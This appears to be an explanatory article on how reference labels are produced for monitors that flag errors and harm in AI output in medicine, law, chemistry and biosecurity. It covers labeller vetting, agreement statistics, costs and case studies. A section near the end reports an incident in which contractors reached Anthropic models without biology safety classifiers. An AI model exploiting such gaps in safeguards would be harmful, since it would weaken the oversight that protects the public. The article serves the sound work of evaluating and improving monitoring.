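# Who labels the ground truth for monitors of AI errors in medicine, law, chemistry and biosecurity

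## What a monitor is and where its labels come from

A monitor is a classifier, probe or language model that reads another AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags errors or harmful content. Chatbots produce too much text for people to check by hand, so a company whose model answers medical questions, drafts legal briefs or handles requests about pathogens may run a monitor over all of it and send only the flagged items to a person. Developers train many monitors on examples, and they need examples to test even a monitor that works from written instructions. Each example has a label that records a verdict on it, such as "contains a factual error" or "dangerous". Reference labels, often called ground truth, are the labels a developer treats as correct when training or scoring the monitor.

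The term "ground truth" suggests more certainty than the labels usually have. In medicine, law, chemistry and biosecurity, the labels come from experts, people with less training, or other AI models. Experts are scarce and expensive, and they miss errors and disagree with one another. A monitor can learn the mistakes in its labels, and a test built on bad labels can make a good monitor look useless. How good can a monitor be when its labels are flawed?

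### One wrong dose, from answer to test item

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put a Reddit user's question about taking paracetamol (acetaminophen) to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model approved 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. It had checked only the daily total of 4,000 mg, which equals the general daily maximum. Each dose is twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

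A team that wants to use this answer to build a monitor first has to decide how much text gets one label. A single label for the whole answer is quick, but it doesn't show where the error is. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, 140 of them from a model instructed to insert an error. They split each answer at its line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer on average. First-pass annotators, who label items without seeing anyone else's verdict, then marked each section as factually correct, factually incorrect, disputed within medicine or free of medical facts. The annotators could also fault a section for its tone of certainty, risk or urgency, and they explained each error in a comment.

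Under that scheme, an annotator would look up the limit for paracetamol, mark the section with the 2,000 mg dose as incorrect and note that the dose is double the limit on the packet. If a colleague had found no error in the same section, an adjudicator would review the conflicting labels and decide between them. Cecil and Freedman then reduced each record to a yes or no on whether the section contains an error, so the section with the doubled dose gets a yes, as a section with a misquoted journal reference might.

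A training example consists of a text and its label. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input while it writes. Their probe gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of belonging to a made-up name, date or citation, and training adjusts the probe until those probabilities come close to the labels. A label can cover a whole phrase when only part of it is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The training objective therefore includes a term that rewards the probe when at least one token in a phrase labelled as made up scores high, while every token in a phrase labelled as supported has to score low. A probe for doses would have the same problem with "2,000 mg".

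The same text and label can serve as a test item if the developer keeps them out of training. The developer runs the monitor on the answer without its label, then compares the monitor's verdict with the label. A wrong label in training is one faulty example among thousands, but in a test it causes a correct verdict to be counted as a mistake.

Developers can also make test items by planting errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one error into each of a set of answers to medical questions without changing anything else, so they knew what was wrong and where. One altered answer gave a hundred times the safe dose, and a grading model using a checklist of criteria gave it the same score as the original. Planting an error does not establish that the rest of the answer is correct. Farrow and colleagues did not verify that the original answers were free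 of errors, so a monitor that flags an original may be right.

### Is it true, and could it do damage?

A factuality label records whether a statement is true, and a harm label records whether it could cause damage or help someone cause it. The paracetamol answer is both false and harmful, but often a statement is only one of these. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would be labelled true and given the most severe harm label, and a mistake in them might make them safer. A wrong publication year in a citation is false but hurts almost nobody. Dual-use content, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm, is even harder to label, because a labeller can't judge from its truth whether a model should have given it out.

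OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of figure for one model. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the model answered 91.4% correctly and 7.9% incorrectly. On conversations that resemble real use, grading models checked its output against OpenAI's policies, and 93.3% of the output in the category for violent wrongdoing passed. Neither figure predicts the other. They also rest on different authorities, because a company can change which text counts as "safe" by rewriting its policy, but it can't change which factual answers are correct.

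In medicine, clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a plainly false claim, such as an invented study, would change what a doctor does. Farrow and colleagues asked twelve clinical reviewers whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, with two reviewers on each of 117 pairs of answers. The reviewers said yes in about 80% of their reviews, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the pairs. They mostly agreed about wrong doses and disagreed mostly about invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and needless advice to seek urgent care.

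### Where the verdicts come from

The obvious source of labels is an expert. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated 888 chatbot responses. Only one physician evaluated each response, so no one can tell from the data where a physician made a mistake.

Trained non-experts can do some of the labeling if they have something to check against. The first-pass annotators of Cecil and Freedman included medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers, and the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer. For adjudication, the project hired general practitioners and, separately, fact-checkers whose task was to compare a section with published medical information.

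Sometimes the correct answer is in a document. Kousar and colleagues took their reference labels from DailyMed, a public collection of official US drug labels, which state the dose, interval and daily limit for each product. Somebody still has to apply the document to each case. They wrote a simple program to extract doses and times from the questions and apply the printed rules, but it could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Two people using a written guide did the labelling instead. Documents can also be wrong. OpenAI found that its agent's more thorough research exposed possible flaws in the grading of SimpleQA, including cases where Wikipedia may be inaccurate.

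Laboratory experiments can settle some claims that no document covers. For example, a chemist can run a proposed reaction and measure what it produces. But experiments are slow, and testing a method of making a pathogen more dangerous would itself be dangerous.

Models are the cheapest source of labels at scale. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with web search to label the names, dates and citations in their training data. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. On text with planted errors, the model caught 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.

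These sources fail on different cases, which is a reason to combine them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) compared three ways of detecting faults planted in AI agents' work on clinical tasks. A grader with reference answers detected 91% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges (language models prompted to grade another model's output) detected 87%, and a rule-based checker detected 71%. But the grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The rule-based checker and the judges together detected 97% of the faults without using reference answers.

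### Precision, recall and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all items that are errors or harms. If 50 of 1,000 passages of medical text contain an error, the prevalence is 5%. If a monitor flags 80 passages and 40 of those 80 contain an error, its recall, the share of errors it catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are errors, is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

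Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same monitor checks 1,000 passages with only 10 errors, it still catches 80% of the errors (8) and flags about 4% of the sound passages (42). Its precision falls to 8 out of 50, or 16%, although the monitor is no worse. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence in the test set, and a test set full of planted or hand-picked errors will overstate the precision of a monitor that has to work where errors are rare.

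All three numbers can be calculated only if someone knows which passages contain errors. Developers rarely have an independent way to find out, so they commonly ask two or more people to label the same passages and measure how often the labelers agree.

### Measuring agreement when errors are rare

Two annotators read 100 passages. Both pass 90, both flag 2, and they split on the other 8, four each way.

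| | B passes | B flags |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 90 | 4 |
| **A flags** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92% of the passages, only slightly more than the roughly 88.7% expected by chance. Each of them passes 94 passages out of 100. If they did that at random, both would pass a given passage with probability 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.8836, and both would flag it with probability 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.0036.

Chance-corrected agreement is the agreement between labellers beyond what guessing would give. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two labellers, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

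κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value fits the table, where the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 10 passages that at least one of them flagged. If each annotator had flagged half of the passages, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

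Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of labellers, even if some of them skipped items. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and in this example it also comes to about 0.29. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on labels.

Real medical labels can fall far below that. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators agreed in about 85% of paired judgments, but with an alpha of only 0.15. Both annotators saw an error in 313 of some 13,200 pairs. Kousar and colleagues had two people label dosing questions, and they agreed on 96.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.945. These labellers had printed limits to apply, and their three possible verdicts (permitted, prohibited, not enough information) were all fairly common, so chance agreement was low.

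Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement on rare categories, so a low value is a reason to check the table it was calculated from before blaming the annotators. A high value can also mislead, because two people with the same training can overlook the same error and be counted as agreeing.

### Why experts' labels are harder to get right

Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a cat, and two people will nearly always agree. Some text is about as easy to label. For a monitor of mathematical reasoning, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) got its labels by having a language model compare each final answer with the known solution, so the model did not have to solve the problem itself.

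Expert fields lack this convenience, first because so few people are qualified to judge. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) add that expertise hardly transfers, even between neighbouring subjects. A cardiologist, for example, cannot reliably judge an answer about cystic fibrosis.

The truth may also be unsettled. Norman and colleagues had experts write reference answers to questions about voting procedure and medical symptoms. The law gives one answer to who can register to vote in Arizona, but whether joint pain and swollen fingers mean psoriatic arthritis may stay open until the tests come back. Norman and colleagues argue that the reference answer should then stay open too. On their automatic measures of hallucination, the physician's answers scored worse than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo,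 an early chatbot model, mainly because the physician made more factual claims. The physician cited no sources and, when pressed for one, answered "med school". Published sources do not always settle a question either. Cecil and Freedman's annotation guide uses how long flu virus survives on household surfaces as its example of a disputed fact, since reliable sources give different times.

Errors are also hard to spot in the text itself, because a chatbot writes a wrong dose as smoothly as a right one and surrounds it with sound advice. In Cecil and Freedman's data, most of the longer answers that got the top overall rating for accuracy had at least one section later found to contain an error. A single first-pass annotator caught 21% of what medical adjudicators judged to be errors.

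Misses on that scale can invalidate a test. Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 look for errors in the same sections and first scored it against the 1,339 sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed. GPT-5 found five of the six sections labeled as errors, but it flagged so many others that its precision was 2%, which made it look useless as a detector. Medical experts then reviewed the disputed sections, including those that only GPT-5 had flagged, and upheld most of the flags. The same output had a precision of 90% against the new reference labels. That figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-5's flags helped decide which sections the experts saw, and the experts read its comments before giving their final verdict. Fresh runs of GPT-5, which had played no part in choosing the sections, had a precision of a little over 80%.

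## Choosing, vetting and paying the people who label

A single first-pass annotator in Cecil and Freedman's project missed about four in five errors. A developer who wants fewer misses can hire better-qualified people or have more people read each answer. Both cost money, and neither helps much if the labellers misunderstand the task.

### Matching the labeller to the task

The qualifications labellers need depend on the task. Checking a dose against a printed limit requires care more than medical training, and the two people who did this for Kousar and colleagues agreed on nearly every question. Deciding whether a chatbot should have sent someone with chest pain to hospital requires clinical judgement.

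Medical imaging projects differ in how much medical training they require of labellers. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues at Google Health (2021) interviewed 12 members of teams that build AI to read medical images. Some of the teams' projects used doctors still in training, and others accepted only doctors who had finished it. The strictest accepted only certified specialists, such as ophthalmologists with a further fellowship in retina or glaucoma. Projects that label text vary too. OpenAI recruited physicians for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, and specialists labelled the biology requests in BioTIER.

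Labellers can be qualified in a field but lack expertise in the specialty an item requires. For example, a lawyer who handles Texas property disputes has no special authority on English employment law. Developers can reduce this problem by recording each labeller's specialty and letting labellers skip items outside it.

Labelling is unfamiliar work even for the right specialist. An ophthalmologist assessing glaucoma risk in a clinic knows the patient's age, family history and eye pressure, and can look up earlier visits. But the labellers in one of the projects had only a single photograph of the retina. A clinical specialist told Freeman and colleagues that a diagnosis based on so little information would be "clinically unacceptable", although it can be useful for screening. Someone labelling a chatbot's answer is similarly limited because they can't ask the patient questions.

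### Testing and training labellers

A medical licence is weak evidence that someone can spot errors in fluent chatbot text, so it makes sense to test candidates on answers whose errors the developer already knows. For example, each candidate could read 40 answers, half of them with a planted error, and pass by finding at least 14 of the 20 errors. A candidate who catches 80% of such errors on average would pass about 91% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 6% of the time. The 20 answers without errors would reveal anyone who flags everything. At ten minutes an answer, the test would take almost seven hours and cost $1,000 per candidate at $150 an hour.

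Shorter tests are much less reliable. With five planted errors and a pass mark of four, the weaker candidate would pass 19% of the time and the stronger one would fail 26% of the time.

The imaging teams put more effort into instructing experts than into screening them. An engineer and a clinical specialist drafted the questions and a written guide together. A small group of trusted labellers tried out both, and the team revised whatever confused the labellers. The team then brought in the larger group, who had to pass a test on the guide before starting.

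One pathology team learned too late that it should have run a pilot. Half of its labellers had read a question one way and half another, and the programme manager concluded that "at least half of our data set was useless". This could have happened even if every labeller was an excellent pathologist.

Labellers also differ in how readily they call something abnormal. In one project, different experts rating glaucoma risk on a four-point scale gave the same image all four ratings. The wording of the question can shift that threshold. For teams that want to miss as few cases as possible, a radiology specialist recommended asking labellers whether a condition can be ruled out, instead of how confident they are that it may be present. For a text monitor, "Can you confirm every claim in this section?" would probably lead to more flags than "Is there an error in this section?", and switching between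 them halfway through a project will produce two kinds of label.

Experts often can't explain their threshold. One described diagnosing glaucoma as "I know it when I see it". So the teams asked about specific visible features as well as the overall verdict, and put example images for each possible answer in the guide.

Even trained labellers may not keep to the guide. Online labelling projects commonly mix in items with known answers to catch a drop in accuracy, but only one of the four imaging teams monitored its labellers automatically once the work had begun, and the others relied on spot checks. Agreement can also serve as a warning. Freeman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Barrett and Sherman in which people tagged the text of court rulings, and agreement on successive batches could reflect the quality of the data.

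### Pay for doctors, lawyers and scientists

Most public information about pay comes from job advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed-matter physics $170, both high-end figures. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of public listings by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate for roles in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 at $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Both firms were advertising to US residents. Part of that gap must come from differences in the work, since the category covers three professions and every level of seniority.

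An advertised rate also does not show how many hours of work a person will get. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who reportedly earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, describes the working conditions behind these rates. It follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. The ad led to a company called Mercor, and she closed the page because she suspected a scam. Some weeks later, still out of work, she got a message inviting her to apply to Mercor, and she did. The company began in 2023 as a recruiter of engineers and now supplies AI developers with professionals of many kinds. Mercor says about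 30,000 of them work on its platform each week.

An AI interviewer questioned Katya about her CV. The job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Nobody told her which company the data was for or how the company would use it. The project stopped two days after she joined and never resumed.

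With that kind of turnover, a developer loses people who have already learned the guide. The developer then has to repeat the pilot and the test with their replacements, or the later labels will follow a slightly different standard from the earlier ones.

### How many labels to buy

The illustrative budget below assumes that every labeller and adjudicator costs $150 an hour and spends ten minutes on an answer, so each reading costs $25.

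| What the developer buys | Readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One label on each of 5,000 answers | 5,000 | $125,000 |
| Two labels on each of 5,000 answers, with a fifth adjudicated | 11,000 | $275,000 |
| One reading of 25,000 random answers, to find 500 errors at 2% prevalence | 25,000 | $625,000 |

At the $400 hourly rate for civil rights attorneys, a ten-minute label would cost about $67. The cost depends as much on the time each label takes as on the rate. Ten minutes is enough for a verdict and a short comment, but the ideal answers and checklists on Katya's project took several hours each.

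The last row also holds only if the reader catches every error. If a reader catches only 21%, as in Cecil and Freedman's data, they will find 105 errors in 25,000 answers. Finding 500 would take about 119,000 answers and cost nearly $3 million. That comparison is rough, because Cecil and Freedman measured misses on sections, not whole answers.

Paying for a second label can find fewer errors than paying one person to read more answers. Suppose each reader catches 60% of errors. At 2% prevalence, the 5,000 answers contain 100 errors, and the first reader finds 60. A second reader whose misses are unrelated to the first reader's finds 24 of the other 40, and both miss 16. The second reading and the adjudication cost $150,000. For the same money, one person could have read another 6,000 answers and found 72 errors.

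If the aim is to collect examples of errors for training, labeling more answers once usually yields more examples than labeling fewer answers twice. A second label does, however, expose sound answers that one reader flagged by mistake.

It is reasonable to spend the extra money on the test set, because with one reader, 40 of the 100 errors are labelled as sound answers, and a monitor that catches them is marked down for false alarms. Labelling 4,000 training answers once and 1,000 test answers twice, with a fifth of the test answers adjudicated, would cost $155,000.

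Two readers with similar training tend to overlook the same plausible mistakes, so a second label helps less than this arithmetic suggests. A third or fourth reader from the same background helps even less. A reader with a different specialty, or one who looks up every claim, may help more.

Lower-paid people can do part of the work. If medical students read all 5,000 answers at $36 an hour, that costs $30,000. If they flag 15% of the answers and a doctor reads only those, the doctor's time adds $18,750, and the total is less than half the cost of having doctors read everything. The doctor can reject the students' false alarms but never sees an error that the students passed. Before relying on this arrangement, a developer should also have a doctor read a random sample of the answers the students passed. The arrangement doesn't really save money if the doctor keeps finding errors in those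 answers.

The arrangement works best when the labeller can look up the answer. Freeman and colleagues cite a review of 57 papers on having non-experts label medical images. The review suggested that several of the tasks might not suit non-experts. Labels from a language model cost even less, but they raise the same worry about what the first reader misses.

### Targeted sampling

Random sampling is expensive because 98 of every 100 answers in the example are sound. Developers can instead use user complaints, a keyword search or a cheap model to pick out the answers most likely to contain errors, and send those to experts.

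Suppose a filter picks out 2,500 of the 25,000 answers, and these contain 350 of the 500 errors. Experts can read them for $62,500, or about $180 per error, compared with $1,250 under random sampling.

The other 150 errors never reach an expert, and they are likely to be of a different kind. A filter that searches for numbers will pick up wrong doses but miss an answer that left out a warning. A monitor trained on the filtered answers may then learn to catch wrong doses and little else, and a test drawn from the same answers won't reveal the problem. If the monitor catches 90% of the errors that the filter picks up and 10% of the rest, recall measured on that test will be 90% when the true figure is 66%.

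Filtering also raises the prevalence of errors, here from 2% to 14%, which makes the monitor's precision look better than it will be in use. The monitor's probabilities become too high as well. If a monitor trained at 14% prevalence assigns an answer a 50% chance of being wrong, the chance in ordinary traffic is about 11%, even if the filter changed only the proportion of errors.

The change in prevalence also affects labellers. Those who see far more disease than they would in an ordinary clinic may start to under-diagnose it, according to Freeman and colleagues. To counter this, one radiology team used its guide to ask labellers to imagine that the images came from a screening clinic in a region where the condition was common.

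The usual correction is to have experts read a sample of the answers the filter rejected. A random 1,000 of the 22,500 rejected answers would cost $25,000 to read and contain about seven errors. Multiplying by 22.5 gives an estimate of about 158 missed errors, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 320 because the sample contains so few. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the filter misses a substantial share of the errors, and the total cost would still be $87,500 instead of $625,000.

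### Fatigue and pasted answers

Katya's second project at Mercor was rating chatbot conversations. The offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. According to 凤凰网, she had lost her first project without warning, so she worked on this one until she could not stay awake. The data does not distinguish labels made at the end of such a session from those made at the start.

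Time spent on each item hints at careless work but is too unreliable to use alone. A 2019 study cited by Freeman and colleagues found this for medical images. An expert may be quick because the case is easy. Items with known answers, spread through the session, are a better check because the developer can compare a labeller's accuracy in the first hour and the fifth. How labellers are paid also matters, because people paid a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry.

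Some labellers hand the work to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up experiment the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate at around 30% among workers given no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

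Those crowd workers were writing summaries in 2023, when chatbots were new. Doctors and lawyers have more to lose professionally, but chatbots are much better now, and a short verdict with a comment is easier to delegate to a chatbot than a summary.

A verdict pasted from a chatbot does more damage than an ordinary mistake. Two labellers who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other, so measured agreement rises even as the labels get worse. If the monitor comes from the same family of models as the chatbot, testing it against those labels partly compares that family with itself.

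### Anthropic's contractors and the missing biology filters

Labellers who work with a capable model need vetting for trustworthiness as well as skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a large failure in the safeguards around such labellers. The company runs classifiers meant to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, however, no such classifier checked conversations on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers.

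Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, which let them ask the model for new answers rather than only rate a fixed set.

Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors that supplied these workers. It now says that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is one of Anthropic's categories for chemical and biological weapons risk. A vendor can confirm that a biologist has a doctorate and still not know what they intend to do.

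The platforms did not record what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had to use one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the raw transcripts. The model read every message people had sent in the period and looked for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model so that the company can fix the weakness.

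Staff read all 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly worrying misuse, but a handful of the conversations had potentially dual-use content. This review is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the other 378, because a sample of 30 could show no misuse even if up to about one in ten of them contained it. Staff also had no reason to open any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 overlooked.

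Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) counters that even a short conversation could help someone trying to make a weapon, since they may be stuck on only one or two problems and a single exchange could solve one. But he agrees with Anthropic that the larger concern is what else the company may have missed. Anthropic wrote that discovering the gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

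Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not cover the feedback platforms as a source of risk, although the gap already existed. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low".

It also disclosed a smaller incident involving labelling vendors. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had used its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, with no biology classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or accessed customer data.

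## Finding the errors in medical answers

A label of "no error" on a statement in a medical answer can mean that the annotator checked the statement and found it true, or that they read it without noticing a problem. Most of the failures in Cecil and Freedman's data were errors that annotators didn't notice. Medical experts upheld 87% of first-pass annotators' flags, but a single annotator flagged only about a fifth of the errors that the experts confirmed.

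What an annotator notices, and how much a label reveals about it, depends partly on how much text gets one label.

### Whole answers, sections, sentences and claims

Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated each whole answer for accuracy on a three-point scale and then went through it section by section. An answer's average rating was only weakly correlated (−0.39) with its share of sections containing an error, so that share accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ratings. Even among short answers with an error in every section, the most common rating was the highest one. This is partly because the ratings came from annotators who had overlooked most of the errors, while the section labels include errors that adjudicators confirmed later. But patients also read for an overall impression, and they could be misled in the same way.

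The size of the unit also changes the error rate. If 5% of claims are wrong and each answer makes 20 claims, about 64% of answers contain at least one error, assuming the errors are spread at random. A rate per answer therefore can't be compared with a rate per claim.

Labeling a section locates an error more precisely, but a section can mix true and false claims. One answer in the dataset listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. This is right for Crohn's disease, but ulcerative colitis usually doesn't impair fat absorption, because it affects the colon. The label records an error without showing which disease it concerns. A section with three errors also gets the same label as a section with one.

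Sentences have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records, both sentence by sentence and claim by claim. For summaries written by a language model, the clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Sentences worked worse in doctors' summaries, which are full of lists and fragments. About a fifth of the sentences in those summaries made no claim that could be true or false.

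Splitting text into claims more than doubled the number of items to label. A language model usually does the splitting, and it can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had ruled out an infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot do.

Claims can also lose their context. A dose that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a four-year-old. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by keeping the relevant conditions attached to each claim.

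Labels on parts of an answer can't mark an omission, because a missing warning isn't in any sentence. A developer who wants a monitor to locate errors probably needs labels on claims or short sections, plus a separate label on the whole answer for anything important it leaves out.

### A second search with GPT-5

Cecil and Freedman built their dataset, MDHJudgments, from questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. A language model drafted the questions and a researcher picked out the realistic ones. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of the answers, and GPT-4.1 wrote the 140 with a planted error. Everyone who read the sections agreed that 2,161 of the 4,377 contained a medical claim.

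After the first-pass annotators finished, GPT-5 searched the same sections for errors and gave a short reason for each flag. Its prompt said that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. Sections with some sign of an error then went to adjudicators.

| Why the section went to adjudicators | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged it | 389 |
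| The answer should have had a planted error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| Every annotator who read it flagged it, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |
| **Total** | **834** |

General practitioners, paid $130 an hour, first judged each section from what they already knew. They then read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, without knowing which came from the model. Separately, fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour, looked for a published source that supported or contradicted each section.

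The medical experts confirmed an error in 692 of the 834 sections, which is about a third of all sections with a claim. The fact-checkers confirmed 596. These totals are high partly because some errors were planted and partly because minor mistakes, such as a nonexistent citation, counted. But many errors were serious. In 35% of their initial judgments, the experts said the section contained incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

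The table shows how well the annotators and models did against each set of reference labels.

| | Precision (medical experts) | Recall (medical experts) | Precision (fact-checkers) | Recall (fact-checkers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 87% | 21% | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5, original run | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, median of nine new runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

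Medical training did not make the first-pass annotators better at finding errors. AI researchers found 37% of the errors the experts labelled, medical students 22% and medical professionals 12%. The groups read different sections, so the ranking is uncertain. A likely reason is that the researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. If so, requiring every annotator to look things up may improve recall more than hiring better-qualified annotators.

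GPT-5 found far more errors than any one person, but it could not replace the human readers because it found no error in about 170 of the sections where the experts confirmed one.

Fact-checkers and medical experts gave the same verdict on about 73% of sections. In one case, they disagreed about a claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. A fact-checker found no mention of this on major hospitals' websites and labelled it a fabrication, but a medical expert accepted it as a possible complication. A verdict may therefore depend on whether the adjudicator relies on published pages or clinical experience, and two doctors can also disagree.

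### Why the same flags scored 2% and 90%

GPT-5's precision was 2% against unanimous first-pass labels and 90% after adjudication, mostly because the annotators had low recall. If two annotators each independently catch 21% of 100 errors, about 4 errors will get two flags, about 33 will get one, and about 62 will get none.

Keeping only unanimous labels removes the 33 errors that just one annotator noticed, but keeps the 62 that both missed and records them as sound text. A perfect detector would flag all 66 remaining errors and get credit for 4, so its precision would be about 7%. A detector that also raised some false alarms would score even lower. Unanimity is not a reliable sign of quality when errors are hard to notice, because it mostly selects text in which nobody noticed anything.

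The 90% is probably too high, because GPT-5's own flags helped choose the sections for adjudication. Errors that only another detector would have found stayed in the data, labeled as correct text. Some apparent false alarms in the new runs of GPT-5 and Gemini may therefore be real errors, and the measured precision of those runs is probably too low.

The adjudicators' procedure also favoured the original run. In 65% of their judgments, medical experts found an error before they read the comments, and in another 20% they found one afterwards. The form for the second step included an instruction to assume that the comments were correct. Comments sometimes helped, as when one expert first passed the section on ulcerative colitis, then read GPT-5's objection and wrote, "I was initially wrong". But a plausible, mistaken comment could have persuaded an expert too, and GPT-5 would then have got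 credit for a false alarm.

The recall estimates are probably too high for both people and models, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. In 35 sections, nobody found the error that GPT-4.1 was asked to plant. This suggests that some errors went unnoticed, although GPT-4.1 may sometimes have failed to plant one. The number of unnoticed errors is unknown, because the adjudicators saw only sections with some sign of an error.

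### Missed errors in MedExpert

A dataset labelled by specialists has the same problem. In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) collected 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that practising clinicians wrote the 108 questions and five models answered each one. Clinicians in the two specialties highlighted false passages, gave their reasons and graded the severity of each error. They also graded omissions from mild to life-threatening. Most answers were read by only one clinician each.

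Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 over this dataset and gave medical experts 124 sections where it disagreed with the published labels. In 65 of these, GPT-5 had flagged an error that was not in the labels, and the experts agreed with it in 51 (78%). In the other 59, the original clinicians had marked an error that GPT-5 did not flag, and the experts agreed with the clinicians in only 32 (54%). The published labels therefore seem to miss some errors and include some doubtful ones.

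Cecil and Freedman warn against treating this as an audit of MedExpert, because they defined errors more broadly than the original clinicians, who were concerned with clinical harm. The original labels missed one answer's false description of patients lying with their feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb through the abdomen. That mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the labels also missed another section that called bleeding after the test normal, when it is a reason to contact a clinician. Differing definitions may also explain some of the rejected flags. One clinician had objected that a 20-week scan cannot detect every abnormality, although the answer never claimed that it could.

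The 78% applies only to disputed sections, so it doesn't measure what share of all the errors in MedExpert the clinicians missed. Still, it is a reason to be careful with results that depend on those labels.

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses MedExpert to test an automatic checker. The checker splits an answer into claims, retrieves ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million medical passages, and has a language model compare the claim with the passages. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, the checker found 17% of the errors that clinicians had marked. Recall rose to 45% when claims with missing or conflicting evidence also counted as errors. Precision was only about 3% to 6%.

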